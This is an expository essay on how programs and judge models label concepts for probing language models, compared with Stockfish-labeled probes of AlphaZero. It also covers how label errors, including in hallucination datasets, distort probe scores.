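# Machine-made concept labels in language-model probing, compared with chess-engine labels

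## What does it mean to let a program label a concept?

Probing is a way of studying what a neural network computes internally. A researcher collects examples, labels each one for some property (this sentence is true, that one is false), runs them through the network, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the numbers inside the network. If the classifier does well on new examples, those numbers carry information about the property. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique for image networks. Azaria and Mitchell later applied it to language models and the truth of statements, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Other researchers have since probed for sentiment, hallucination, refusal and uncertainty, as listed in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026). *Building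 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that this work informed the probes Google now runs in its Gemini models.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Signals to Transfer* that automated scorers have become common practice in their field, the detection of wrong answers, because human annotation at scale is expensive. A *labeler* is any program, classifier or model that assigns labels, and a *machine-made label* is a label it assigns.

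Researchers who study chess networks faced this situation earlier. The chess engine Stockfish used to score positions with a *handcrafted evaluation*, a human-written formula that adds up terms such as material (the value of the pieces) and king safety. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used those terms as concept labels and predicted many of them from the numbers that AlphaZero, a network that learned chess by playing against itself, computes internally.

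### A small probe, worked through

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the surrounding text. The numbers at an inner layer are called *activations*. Gemma-2-9B-IT, the model probed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), has 42 layers and computes 3,584 numbers per token at each.

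For simplicity, this example has only two. The four training sentences come from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which reads the activations at the full stop, where the model seems to gather information about the whole sentence. The activations in this example are invented.

- "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." True, activations (3, 1).
- "The city of Toronto is in Canada." True, activations (2, 3).
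- "The city of Hanoi is in Poland." False, activations (1, 2).
- "The city of Chicago is in Canada." False, activations (0, 0).

The true sentences average (2.5, 2) and the false ones (0.5, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 1), which is already a probe whose score is twice the first activation plus the second. Both true sentences score 7, and the false ones score 4 and 0, so a cut-off at 4.5, halfway between the class averages of 7 and 2, separates them. Marks and Tegmark found that probes of this simple kind generalize about as well as those trained by more elaborate methods. The more usual method, logistic regression, also produces a weighted sum of activations, but finds the weights by optimization. When the label is a number, such as an engine's score for a position, the probe is a regression, and the *residual* is the label minus the probe's prediction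 for one example.

Now for six new sentences, with invented scores again.

| Test sentence | In fact | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | 8 |
| The city of Madrid is in Spain. | true | 6 |
| The city of Paris is not in Poland. | true | 3 |
| The city of Lima is in Chile. | false | 5 |
| The city of Oslo is in Kenya. | false | 2 |
| The city of Cairo is in Brazil. | false | 1 |

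Papers usually summarize such a result with the *AUC* (many write AUROC), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Three true and three false sentences make nine true-false pairs. The true sentence scores higher in every pair except one, where the true sentence that Paris is not in Poland scores below the false one that Lima is in Chile. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89.

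A direction can also be used for *steering*, which means adding it to the activations while the model runs. Adding (2, 1) to the activations of the Hanoi sentence gives (3, 3), which scores 9, well on the "true" side. Only an experiment can show whether the model then behaves as though the sentence were true. Marks and Tegmark report that interventions of this sort did make their models treat false statements as true. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steer in the same way with character traits such as sycophancy. They multiply the direction by a strength between 0 and 2.5 and have a *judge model*, a language model prompted to assign labels or grades, rate each output from 0 to 100 for the trait.

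### The concept, the labeler and the model

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a user-defined function on the network's input. A concept label is the output of such a function. In chess, the function takes a position and returns a number. The definition does not involve meaning, and it applies equally well to text, where the function takes a sentence and returns "true" or "false".

A single word like "truthfulness" can refer to three different things. The first is the *target concept*, the property that the researcher wants to study. The second is the labeler's function, which may agree with the target concept on most inputs and differ from it on others. The third is whatever the model itself represents, which nobody observes directly and which the probe tries to read from the activations. A probe's score measures how closely its readings match the labeler's output, but the researcher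 wants to know about the target concept.

The six test sentences show how much these can differ. Suppose a crude labeler marks every sentence that contains "not" as false and gets everything else right. It makes one mistake in six, on Paris-not-in-Poland. Graded against this labeler, the probe has two positives (scores 8 and 6) and four negatives (5, 3, 2 and 1). Every positive outranks every negative, so its AUC rises from 0.89 to 1.0. A flawless detector of truth would output 1 for each true sentence and 0 for each false one. Graded against the same labels, it ranks the positive higher in six of the eight positive-negative pairs and ties in the other two, because it also gives Paris-not-in-Poland a 1. Its AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. That figure is the *label ceiling*, the highest score that a perfect detector of the target concept could reach when graded against faulty labels. The probe is a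 worse detector of truth, but it scores above the ceiling because it shares the labeler's mistake.

Negation is a realistic example of a weak spot. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's truthfulness probes failed to generalize to statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that the probes may have picked up features that only correlate with truth in their training data. A held-out test set offers little protection against this if the same labeler labeled it too. McGrath and colleagues make a related point about chess, that a feature that correlates with the concept will usually do so in new positions too, and the probe's score doesn't distinguish the two.

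Even with correct labels, a probe may learn to detect something other than truth. On plain city sentences, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to its text, so a probe could score well there by detecting probable text. On the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe trained on both sets at once would do poorly if it relied on text probability.

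### Where the labels come from

Labelers differ in how they define a concept, and the strictest use an exact rule. In McGrath and colleagues' bishop-pair example, the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The labeler can't get the concept wrong, because the rule is the concept. Arithmetic likewise determines the label for Marks and Tegmark's sentence "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." The labels for their city sentences are nearly as reliable, though they depend on a correct list of cities and countries.

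A heuristic formula is just as explicit, but somebody had to make up its numbers. *King Safety*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, describes how Stockfish measured danger to a king. An attack on the squares around the king counted 2 units if it came from a knight or bishop, 3 from a rook and 5 from a queen, and a safe check by a queen next to the king added 6 more. A table then converted the total to a score. An attack by a knight and a queen totaled 7 units, which converted to 9 hundredths of a pawn. Adding the queen check brought the total to 13 units, or 30 hundredths. The rules of chess don't determine that a queen's attack is worth 5 units rather than 4. Text has formulas like this too. ROUGE, which Srey and colleagues tried as a labeler, grades an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer.

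Keyword rules are even cruder. Jia and Mu introduced an error into one step of a model's written reasoning, made the model continue from there, and sorted the continuations by whether the model silently ignored the error, corrected it openly, or followed it to a wrong answer. Their initial rule counted a continuation as an open correction if it contained "wait" or "actually". The rule could classify 59% of the continuations, and it got some of those wrong.

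When the program is a trained classifier, people label examples, a model is fitted to those labels, and the concept becomes whatever the fitted model outputs. Nobody writes down a definition. Perspective API, a widely used scorer of toxic comments, works this way, as does AlignScore, which is trained to rate whether one text supports another. Srey and colleagues compared AlignScore, ROUGE and a judge model as sources of labels for probes. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUC. Srey and colleagues recommend judge models for that reason and because a judge captures meaning better than word overlap does. The AUC alone would be weak evidence for the recommendation, since labels can be easy to predict even when they are wrong.

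A judge model takes its definition of a concept from a prompt, and changing the prompt can greatly change the labels. Jia and Mu replaced their keyword rule with a judge, then re-judged the same 15,336 continuations under four versions of the prompt. The share labeled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The label for following the error to a wrong answer stayed fixed by design, because they re-judged only the other continuations.

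Sometimes a text is labeled by how it was produced, and no one inspects it. Zeng and colleagues prompt a model with an instruction to show a trait and with an instruction not to, then take the difference between the two sets of average activations. A language model often writes the paired instructions as well, in the procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. This method takes little work, but it assumes that the model followed its instructions, which is not always true. One of the two models that Zeng and colleagues examined refused to write any examples for the trait "evil", so they had no positive set. Kramár and colleagues had a subtler problem when they used Gemini to rewrite attack requests as stories. A rewrite could make a malicious request harmless but leave it labeled "attack", so they added an automatic check that the response to each rewritten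 request was harmful.

To evaluate any of these labelers, a researcher needs *human reference labels*, which people assign under a stated definition. These can also be wrong: Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label their short attack prompts, but still suspect that labeling errors explain some of the poor results on jailbreaks built from such prompts.

### An engine term beside a text classifier

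How well lessons from chess apply to language models depends partly on what kind of labeler a chess engine is. The table compares a king-safety term from an older version of Stockfish with the two most common labelers in language-model work.

| Property | King-safety term | Trained text classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output each time? | Yes, within one version | Yes, while its weights stay fixed | Not always: sampling and prompt wording can change it |
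| Readable definition? | Yes, in the source code | No, only the instructions given to its annotators | The prompt, though not how the model applies it |
| Built for another purpose? | Yes, choosing moves | Usually, for example moderating comments | The model yes, the prompt no |
| Could an independent truth overrule it? | Not the term alone; the whole evaluation, in principle | Depends on the concept | Depends on the concept |

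Stockfish looks ahead through sequences of captures before it relies on its formula, so the formula never had to account for a queen that is about to be captured. This is sensible in an engine, but the formula alone doesn't fully describe the position, and a researcher who uses it as a label gets a label with the same omission.

Chess labels are not always easier to check against facts than language labels. A chess position does have a true value (won, lost or drawn with best play), and McGrath and colleagues count this verifiable truth among the attractions of the game. But that value can correct only the engine's total score. It doesn't determine how many hundredths of a pawn a king's exposure is worth, and McGrath and colleagues concede that taking Stockfish as ground truth is an arbitrary choice, since other engines and other versions would differ. A label for "Lima is in Chile" can be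 checked more firmly than a king-safety score, while a toxicity label can be checked only against people's judgment.

The engine term's clearest advantage was that people could read it. Stockfish lost this advantage in version 16.1, when its developers removed the handcrafted evaluation and moved entirely to neural networks; version 18 uses a newer network, according to the Stockfish release notes. The current engine is therefore a repeatable but opaque labeler, much like a text classifier.

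### Random and patterned errors

Two labelers can make the same number of mistakes but affect the results very differently. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on the true class. Suppose an annotator knows every answer but hits the wrong key for one true sentence in ten and one false sentence in fifty, whatever the sentences are about. These errors are random in this sense even though the rates differ between the classes, because nothing else in the text affects them.

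A *patterned error* depends on some feature of the text, such as its length or a word it contains. Jia and Mu's keyword rule made errors of this kind. Some of the false steps they inserted contained words like "actually", which led the rule to count the continuation as an open correction even though the model had corrected nothing. The errors depended on the type of inserted text, which also affected the activations. On the same activations, a probe reached 99.9% accuracy with the rule's labels and 75.0% with the judge's. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to the pattern in the rule's labels.

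Automatic graders can make systematic errors because of formatting alone. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) studies probes that look for the point where a model's reasoning goes wrong. Its stored labels count any answer the grader could not parse as incorrect, so a correct answer is labeled wrong if its layout is too unusual for the grader to parse. The stored labels also mark some other correct answers as incorrect, but correcting those labels had little effect. One miss rate fell from 0.797 to 0.779, and no other reported figure changed by more.

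An error rate alone does not show whether the errors are random or patterned. When two human annotators checked 500 of Jia and Mu's continuations, the labels they agreed on matched the judge's three-way labels 76.0% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the judge labeled a continuation as openly correcting the error when both people had labeled it as silently ignoring the error. These mismatches could still be random if every silent case was equally likely to be mislabeled. If the mislabeled cases share a phrase or a type of question, the error is patterned, and a probe can learn the phrase.

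## What did engine-labeled probes of chess networks show about their labels?

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts without seeing any human games. They used programs to label every position in 100,000 recorded games because there were far too many for a panel of grandmasters to annotate. Their results depend on those programs in ways that readers can't see from the probe scores alone.

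### The experiment

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an expected result, and the search uses both to decide which continuations to explore. McGrath and colleagues probed only the network, which has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. They probed its layers at checkpoints, which are copies saved over a million training steps, to see at which layer and stage of training a concept became readable.

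Some of the labels came from Stockfish 8, released in 2016, which reports the separate terms of its handcrafted evaluation, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, along with their total. For most terms the label was White's value minus Black's. The team also wrote 116 concepts of its own, such as whether a position contains a fork, a pin or a contested open file. After removing duplicates, it used 100,000 positions to train the probe for each numeric concept, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts it balanced positive and negative examples, which left the rarest concept with 50,363 training positions.

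The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint. A probe with 16,384 weights can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, so they used sparse regression, which penalizes large weights and pushes most weights to zero. Keeping the probe simple also matters for interpreting the results, because a powerful enough probe could compute a chess concept itself from the positions of the pieces.

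For numeric concepts the score was r², which compares the probe's squared errors with the spread of the labels. Suppose Stockfish scores five positions at +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 pawns, and the probe predicts +1.5, +1, 0, −1 and −1.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the labels' squared distances from their mean of 0 add up to 10. So r² is 1 − 0.5/10, or 0.95, whereas a probe that always predicted the mean would get 0.

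One control used the raw encoding of the board as the probe's input instead of the network's activations, which shows how much the network's own computation adds. The other used random numbers as labels to check whether the probe could fit arbitrary targets. Both controls test the probe, so neither would reveal a mistake in Stockfish's king-safety formula.

### What the scores depended on

The probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from step 64,000 of the network's training onward. The r² was very low early in training, began to climb substantially after about 16,000 steps, and leveled off around 128,000, so the network had learned something that let the probe predict the total. A second training run gave very similar results.

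Because the total is a sum, a probe can predict it well without recovering every term. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a study of the chess network Leela Chess Zero, notes that the material term dominates the total. If material accounted for, say, 80% of the variance in the total and were uncorrelated with the other terms, a probe that recovered only material, but did so perfectly, would have an r² of 0.80. The high score is good evidence that AlphaZero tracks roughly who is ahead, but much weaker evidence that it evaluates a position as Stockfish does.

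The "threats" term had a relatively low r², yet probes did well on two specific threats, a possible queen capture and a threatened checkmate. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may evaluate threats differently from Stockfish, or may spread the information over so many activations that a sparse probe misses much of it.

The first explanation works only if the network has already merged the threats into a single value. Suppose Stockfish's label is 2a + 3b, where a counts attacks on knights and b counts attacks on rooks, and AlphaZero's own valuation is a + 4b. If the network stores a and b separately, a linear probe can learn the weights 2 and 3 and score perfectly, whatever AlphaZero's valuation is. If the network has merged them into a + 4b, the score will drop, but the loss can be small. With a and b uncorrelated and equally variable, the best possible r² is 14²/(13 × 17), or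 0.89. A low score could therefore mean that the network computes no threats, that it has combined them in its own way, or that the probe was too sparse to find them. The success with queen captures and mate threats makes it unlikely that the network computes no threats.

A sparsity penalty can lower a probe's score even when the network's activations contain the information. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical set of activations, one per square, each active when a capturable queen stands on its square. The penalty could leave the probe with weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, so it would miss capturable queens elsewhere.

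The most awkward case is Stockfish's material term, whose r² fell in the later layers once training had passed 100,000 steps. In the same network, the simpler difference in piece counts, which could also reasonably be called "material", became more readable with depth. Stockfish's term combines piece counts with adjustments that depend on the position.

McGrath and colleagues take the decline as evidence that AlphaZero treats material imbalance differently from Stockfish, as an earlier analysis of its games had suggested. Elsewhere they explain similar declines, including the one for threats, by proposing that the network uses the information in its early layers and then discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The r² values are consistent with both explanations. The paper cites the same plot for the material term and for "imbalance", a separate Stockfish term that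 scores combinations of pieces, so it is unclear which decline they are using as evidence. For imbalance, a separate result gives the claim some support. When the team predicted AlphaZero's value output from six Stockfish terms, imbalance contributed almost nothing, so AlphaZero may have little use for that quantity as Stockfish defines it.

In later work on AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions along which positions with a concept score higher than positions without it, then measured how often this held for new positions. At layer 19 it held 99% of the time for labels about which pieces are on the board and 100% for labels about openings, but only 76% for Stockfish's terms. The lower figure could be due to idiosyncratic labels or to harder concepts, since king safety takes more work to compute than the presence of a rook.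 The comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

One way to separate them is to use concepts that are strategically meaningful but have exact labels. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this for an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Their concepts included patterns of cells, known to Hex players, that guarantee a connection. They made 2,500 boards per concept without using an engine to label them. For positive examples, they placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For negative examples, they scattered the pattern's pieces. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which kept all the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. They then subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on the rearranged boards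 from the accuracy of probes trained on the originals. To test the agent's use of a concept without a probe, they also built positions that it would lose unless it played the concept's move.

Making the labels exact meant narrowing the concept. One of the Hex concepts is the dead cell, a cell that cannot affect the outcome whoever fills it. Deciding whether a cell is dead is difficult in general, so Lovering and colleagues used known patterns where it is easy. Their labels are correct for those patterns but leave out other dead cells.

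### The twelve positions

McGrath and colleagues then examined the positions where the probe's prediction and Stockfish's score differed most. They took the probe for the total score at layer 10 of the final checkpoint and selected the 15 of 30,000 test positions (0.05%) with the largest squared residuals. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favorable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often without giving up anything for it.

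Suppose, for example, that Black's queen has just taken White's queen on d1 and a white rook can recapture. Black has an extra queen, so a formula based only on the current board gives a score of about −9 pawns. When the rook recaptures on the next move, the material is level again.

That −9 is not a problem for Stockfish, because its search extends the line until the captures are over. According to McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero's search instead stops at a fixed depth, possibly halfway through an exchange, and the network must evaluate the position as it stands. Representing what will happen next would therefore help the network evaluate such positions. Probes can also read mate threats from the network, which is separate evidence that it looks at least one move ahead.

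Suppose the probe predicts −3 for the position on d1. The residual is −9 − (−3) = −6, and its square is 36. With this position added to the five in the earlier example, the squared errors add up to 36.5 and the squared distances of the labels from their new mean of −1.5 add up to 77.5, so r² drops from 0.95 to 0.53. If the probe had predicted 0, which is a better judgment of the position, r² would have been −0.05. Real test sets contain few such positions, so the effect on the overall score is much smaller, but a disagreement with the label still lowers r² even when the label is the worse description.

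The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if White could take Black's queen in one position out of ten, which seems too high, the probability that White could do so in all of 12 randomly chosen positions would be one in a trillion. McGrath and colleagues also say that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not adjust the cutoff. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the outliers lay close together. Many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained no outliers, which suggests that the outliers have something in common beyond an extreme score.

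It is harder to tell whose evaluation the residual reflects. The probe learned to predict Stockfish's score, so its output mixes Stockfish's evaluation with whatever the selected activations encode. The activations that best predict who is ahead apparently also respond to a queen that White can capture, which pulls the prediction away from Stockfish's score. Comparing AlphaZero's own value output with Stockfish's score in the same positions would test more directly whether the two engines evaluate them differently. The paper says that the example is likely to be exceptional and that many prediction errors are probably simple failures of the probe.

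The case is persuasive because the labeler was well understood. Anyone familiar with Stockfish's search could explain the omission, and a chess player could check the 12 positions by eye. Disagreements between a language model and its labeler are usually harder to interpret because the labeler's omissions are less well documented.

### Stockfish 8 as a frozen labeler

McGrath and colleagues concede that their choice of ground truth is arbitrary and add that no individual grandmaster's assessment would match Stockfish's formula. Some of their concepts are simple facts about the board. "Threats", however, combines facts (which pieces are under attack) with a judgment of how much each attack is worth, and that judgment varies between engines and between people. A panel of grandmasters would therefore produce different labels from Stockfish's, but they would be just as much a matter of opinion.

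Researchers who want a readable evaluation from Stockfish have to use an old version, because the engine no longer has one. Sandmann and colleagues report that Stockfish relied on a handcrafted evaluation from its first release in 2008 until 2020, when version 12 made a small neural network the main evaluation, and that the developers removed the handcrafted code in 2023. The formula behind McGrath and colleagues' labels was therefore already a secondary part of the engine when they published the peer-reviewed version of their study in November 2022.

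Studies that probe chess networks have mostly used Stockfish 8 because it was AlphaZero's opponent in the matches that made AlphaZero famous. A widely read book on AlphaZero's style analyzes those games. McGrath and colleagues chose version 8 so that readers could compare their results with the book, and Sandmann and colleagues chose it so that readers could compare theirs with both the book and McGrath's results. A frozen labeler makes studies comparable, a benefit that text classifiers lack when their operators update them. But any quirk of the 2016 formula reappears in every study that uses it, so their agreement can't show whether the quirk matters.

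Stockfish 8 is out of date, but Sandmann and colleagues argue that its playing strength is irrelevant because they use its terms as readable functions of a position, not as an oracle. They use a newer version, Stockfish 17.1 with search, in another part of the paper, where they need to know whether a move really wins, draws or loses.

The strength of this defense depends on the claim. The basic measurement is the average change that a layer's favored moves would make to a Stockfish term, with each move weighted by the probability the layer gives it. Suppose three legal moves would change the king-safety term by +20, −30 and 0 hundredths of a pawn. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average change of 10 − 9 + 0, or +1. A later layer with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an average change of 16 − 3 + 0, or +13. The later layer gives more probability to the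 move that raises the term, whether or not the term is a good measure of king safety.

Sandmann and colleagues go further. They conclude that Leela's late layers contain a preference for safe play, which makes the network abandon winning sacrifices it had found in earlier layers. This conclusion depends on what the terms mean, not only on whether a probe can read them. They acknowledge that the terms are proxies and that they chose to group threats and king safety under "safety".

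Their best evidence comes from steering, in which they shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This raised the share of chess puzzles it solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what random directions achieved. On a separate set of puzzles that the network had solved at an intermediate layer but failed in its final output, the same shift led it to solve 71.7%. A puzzle counted as solved when the network found the winning moves (or another checkmate), so Stockfish 8's formula supplied the direction but was not used for grading.

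Sandmann and colleagues tested across Stockfish's terms whether steering effects could be explained by move types, since the threats term might only mark captures and checks, which are common in puzzle solutions. Terms that were better at telling move types apart tended to steer more strongly, with a correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of abandoned solutions. But three of the four safety-related terms worked better than their link to move types predicted, opponent threats by the most. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly above the prediction. These results make "safety" a reasonable name for what the steering changed, though the evidence for that name comes more from these tests than from Stockfish's wording.

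### Claims to test on language models

The chess studies suggest six claims about machine-made labels. None of them depends on chess, but each could fail for text.

1. A probe can score well on a composite label by recovering only its largest component, as a probe for Stockfish's total could do with material.
2. A low score on a composite label does not show that the model lacks the components. The model may have combined them differently, or the probe may be too restricted to find them.
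3. Controls that use random labels or raw inputs test the probe, and systematic mistakes in the labels can pass through both.
4. A labeler's omissions follow from the job it was built for. A researcher who knows that job can predict some of the omissions before training a probe.
5. When a labeler omits something that the model represents, the largest residuals will tend to share a visible feature. Finding it requires someone who can judge the examples without the labeler's help.
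6. A labeler need not be accurate to be useful, provided that its function is readable and fixed and the conclusions are about that function.

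## How are model answers labeled true or false, and how often are the labels wrong?

Marks and Tegmark knew which of their city sentences were true because they built them from a list of cities and countries. In studies of *hallucination*, fluent output that is factually wrong, a labeler instead has to decide whether an answer is correct after the model writes it. The four common procedures differ mainly in what the labeler can consult, and each tends to produce its own kind of error.

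### Matching words against a reference

The simplest labeler checks whether a known correct answer appears in the model's output. Suppose the question is "Who wrote under the name George Eliot?" and the only reference answer is "Mary Ann Evans". The labeler marks "That was Mary Ann Evans" as true, but it also marks the wrong answer "Charlotte Brontë, not Mary Ann Evans" as true. It marks "Marian Evans, the English novelist" as false, although Evans also used that form of her name.

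Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, use a two-step version on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They first search each output for any accepted answer, ignoring capitalization, and then send the outputs without a match to a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B. The judge can accept "Marian Evans", but it never receives the Brontë answer, because the first step has already accepted it. That mistake is probably rare in short answers, where a model seldom names the right person only to rule her out, but longer answers give more opportunities for it.

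They don't use word matching on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, because a truthful answer may share few words with the reference answer.

### A judge with reference answers

A judge model that receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer can match "Marian Evans" to "Mary Ann Evans". It is less reliable on answers that hedge. Suppose the question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and the reference answer is "Nothing in particular". The answer "There is no good evidence that it causes arthritis" is right, but a strict judge may mark it wrong because it doesn't explicitly say that nothing happens.

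Lin, Hilton and Evans, who created TruthfulQA, fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on human ratings to grade the answers. Recent studies prompt a general-purpose model instead. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to grade answers on 17 datasets that range from trivia to computer code. The model is given the correct references and, where a dataset lists them, known wrong answers. The wrong answers should help it recognize misconceptions, because they state the popular error explicitly.

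Their judge can also label an answer as an abstention, and they leave abstentions out of the evaluation. Derogar Odolou and colleagues do the same with refusals. On TruthfulQA this removed 29 of Mistral's 817 answers and 8 of Qwen's. The numbers are small, but a probe trained on such data has no examples of "I don't know" to learn from, and its score doesn't measure how it would rate such an answer.

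A judge that relies on references can also mislabel a correct answer that the references omit. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, try to catch these cases. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, first compares each answer with the reference. If it labels the answer as hallucinated, they prompt it again to judge the answer without the reference, using only its own knowledge. If it now labels the answer as correct, they discard the answer.

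The second look removed about 3% of the answers on TriviaQA but between 18% and 25% on SQuAD, probably because SQuAD's questions were written for particular passages, which the models never saw. Without the passage, a question may have several good answers, but the reference gives only the one in the passage. The share of SQuAD training answers discarded also rose from 17.8% for the smallest of the three models to 23.9% for the largest, which would fit with stronger models giving more correct answers that the reference doesn't cover.

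The check works in one direction only. An answer that the judge wrongly accepts at first never gets a second look.

### A judge relying on its own knowledge

Some prompts have no reference answers. LongFact, for example, asks for long, detailed answers on factual topics, and Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini label the responses from its own knowledge, without a search.

The judge may share the model's mistakes. Suppose a guidebook misprinted a small museum's opening year as 1931 instead of 1932, and several websites copied the error. A model trained on those websites writes "1931", and a judge trained on them too will probably mark this as correct. Asking the judge again won't help. On LongFact, the second pass removed only 1.4% to 6.6% of the answers, which Fujikawa and Sato attribute to both passes relying on the same knowledge. Low disagreement between the two passes is therefore no evidence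 that the labels are right.

These labels also call for caution because each one covers a whole answer, and a longer answer makes more claims and so has more chances to contain an error. Fujikawa and Sato collected answers at two lengths, one with three aspects of the topic and a limit of 256 tokens, the other with ten aspects and a limit of 1,024. If each aspect independently had a 5% chance of containing an error, about 14% of the three-aspect answers and 40% of the ten-aspect answers would contain at least one.

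For two of the three models, the share of training answers labeled as hallucinated fell instead, from 14.8% to 3.6% for LLaMA-3.3-70B and from 12.3% to 7.0% for Mistral-Nemo. The longer prompt may have led the models to make safer claims. The judge may also miss errors such as a wrong date in a thousand tokens of otherwise sound text. Human labels for a sample of the long answers could show whether it does.

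### A judge with web search

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use Claude 4 Sonnet to label individual names, dates, places, figures and citations in long answers. The model picks out each item, searches the web for it and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers count items with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

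In the sentence "Anna Berg founded the museum, which opened in 1931," the labeler marks "Anna Berg" and "1931" and searches for both. If the search returns the websites that copied the guidebook's wrong date, the labeler labels "1931" as "Supported". If Berg did found the museum but only a printed local history mentions her, the search finds nothing and the labeler labels her name "Insufficient Information". The true statement is then recorded in the data as a hallucination.

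The prompt makes the second mistake more likely because it instructs the labeler to be skeptical about obscure claims and not to guess. This is reasonable for a fact-checker, but it raises the chance that a true claim will be labeled "hallucinated" if it is obscure, so the error is systematic.

Labeling single items also works poorly for some errors. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution and a real year, but the person may not have been elected then. In such cases the labeler often marks the whole phrase, so the researchers' "entities" include phrases as well as single items.

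The labeler can hallucinate too. In one example from the paper, it objected to a figure for Accel Partners' investment in Facebook, though the text never mentioned Accel Partners. The researchers discard any marked item that doesn't appear word for word in the answer. This removes invented items but doesn't correct wrong labels on real ones.

### What the audits found

Fujikawa and Sato could not label their own models' answers by hand at the scale they needed, so they tested GPT-5 mini as a judge on 2,000 TruthfulQA answers that came with human labels. A second check removed 147 of these answers. GPT-5 mini agreed with the human label on 95.3% of the remaining 1,853. It marked 83 of the 980 human-correct answers as wrong (8.5%), but only 4 of the 873 human-incorrect answers as right (0.5%). The 83 were typically hedged or incomplete answers.

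The 147 discarded answers make the 95.3% agreement harder to interpret. The judge had labeled all of them wrong on its first pass. That pass alone would have agreed with people on 88% of the 2,000 answers if people had labeled all 147 correct, and on 96% if they had labeled none correct. The reported agreement describes the kind of labels the probes were trained on, but it was measured after the filter had removed many of the contested cases.

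The error rates also don't carry over to other datasets. On TriviaQA, the judge labeled 406 of LLaMA-3.3-70B's 5,362 test answers as hallucinated. If it had wrongly flagged 8.5% of correct answers there too, it would have flagged about 450 even if every answer had been correct. Its false-alarm rate must therefore be lower on TriviaQA, where most answers are names, dates and other short facts. On LongFact, the judge could be more or less accurate, and Fujikawa and Sato say explicitly that the audit doesn't establish the accuracy of those labels.

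Obeso and colleagues ran two main checks. In the first, a person looked up 50 of the marked items without seeing the labeler's verdicts and agreed with 84% of them. With a sample of 50, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. This check also can't detect errors the labeler failed to mark, because the person only looked at marked items.

For the second check, the researchers had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as conversation so that the labeler couldn't recognize the text. They also had a model plant subtle errors, such as a changed date or a misattributed quotation, and recorded where each one was. Across 100 texts, the labeler caught 729 of 904 planted errors, a recall of 80.6%. It gave the right label to every planted error it marked, but it didn't mark the other 175. It also flagged as wrong 15.8% of the items it marked in the unchanged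 parts.

A false-positive rate of 15.8% can make a large share of the "hallucinated" labels wrong. Suppose a labeler checks 100 items in a model's answers, 20 fabricated and 80 real. If it flags all 20 fabricated items and 15.8% of the real ones (about 13), then 13 of the 33 items labeled "hallucinated" (39%) would be real. If 50 of the 100 items were fabricated, that share would be 14%.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up. The rephrasing could in principle have introduced other errors, which would make some of the apparent false alarms correct, but they report seeing no sign of this.

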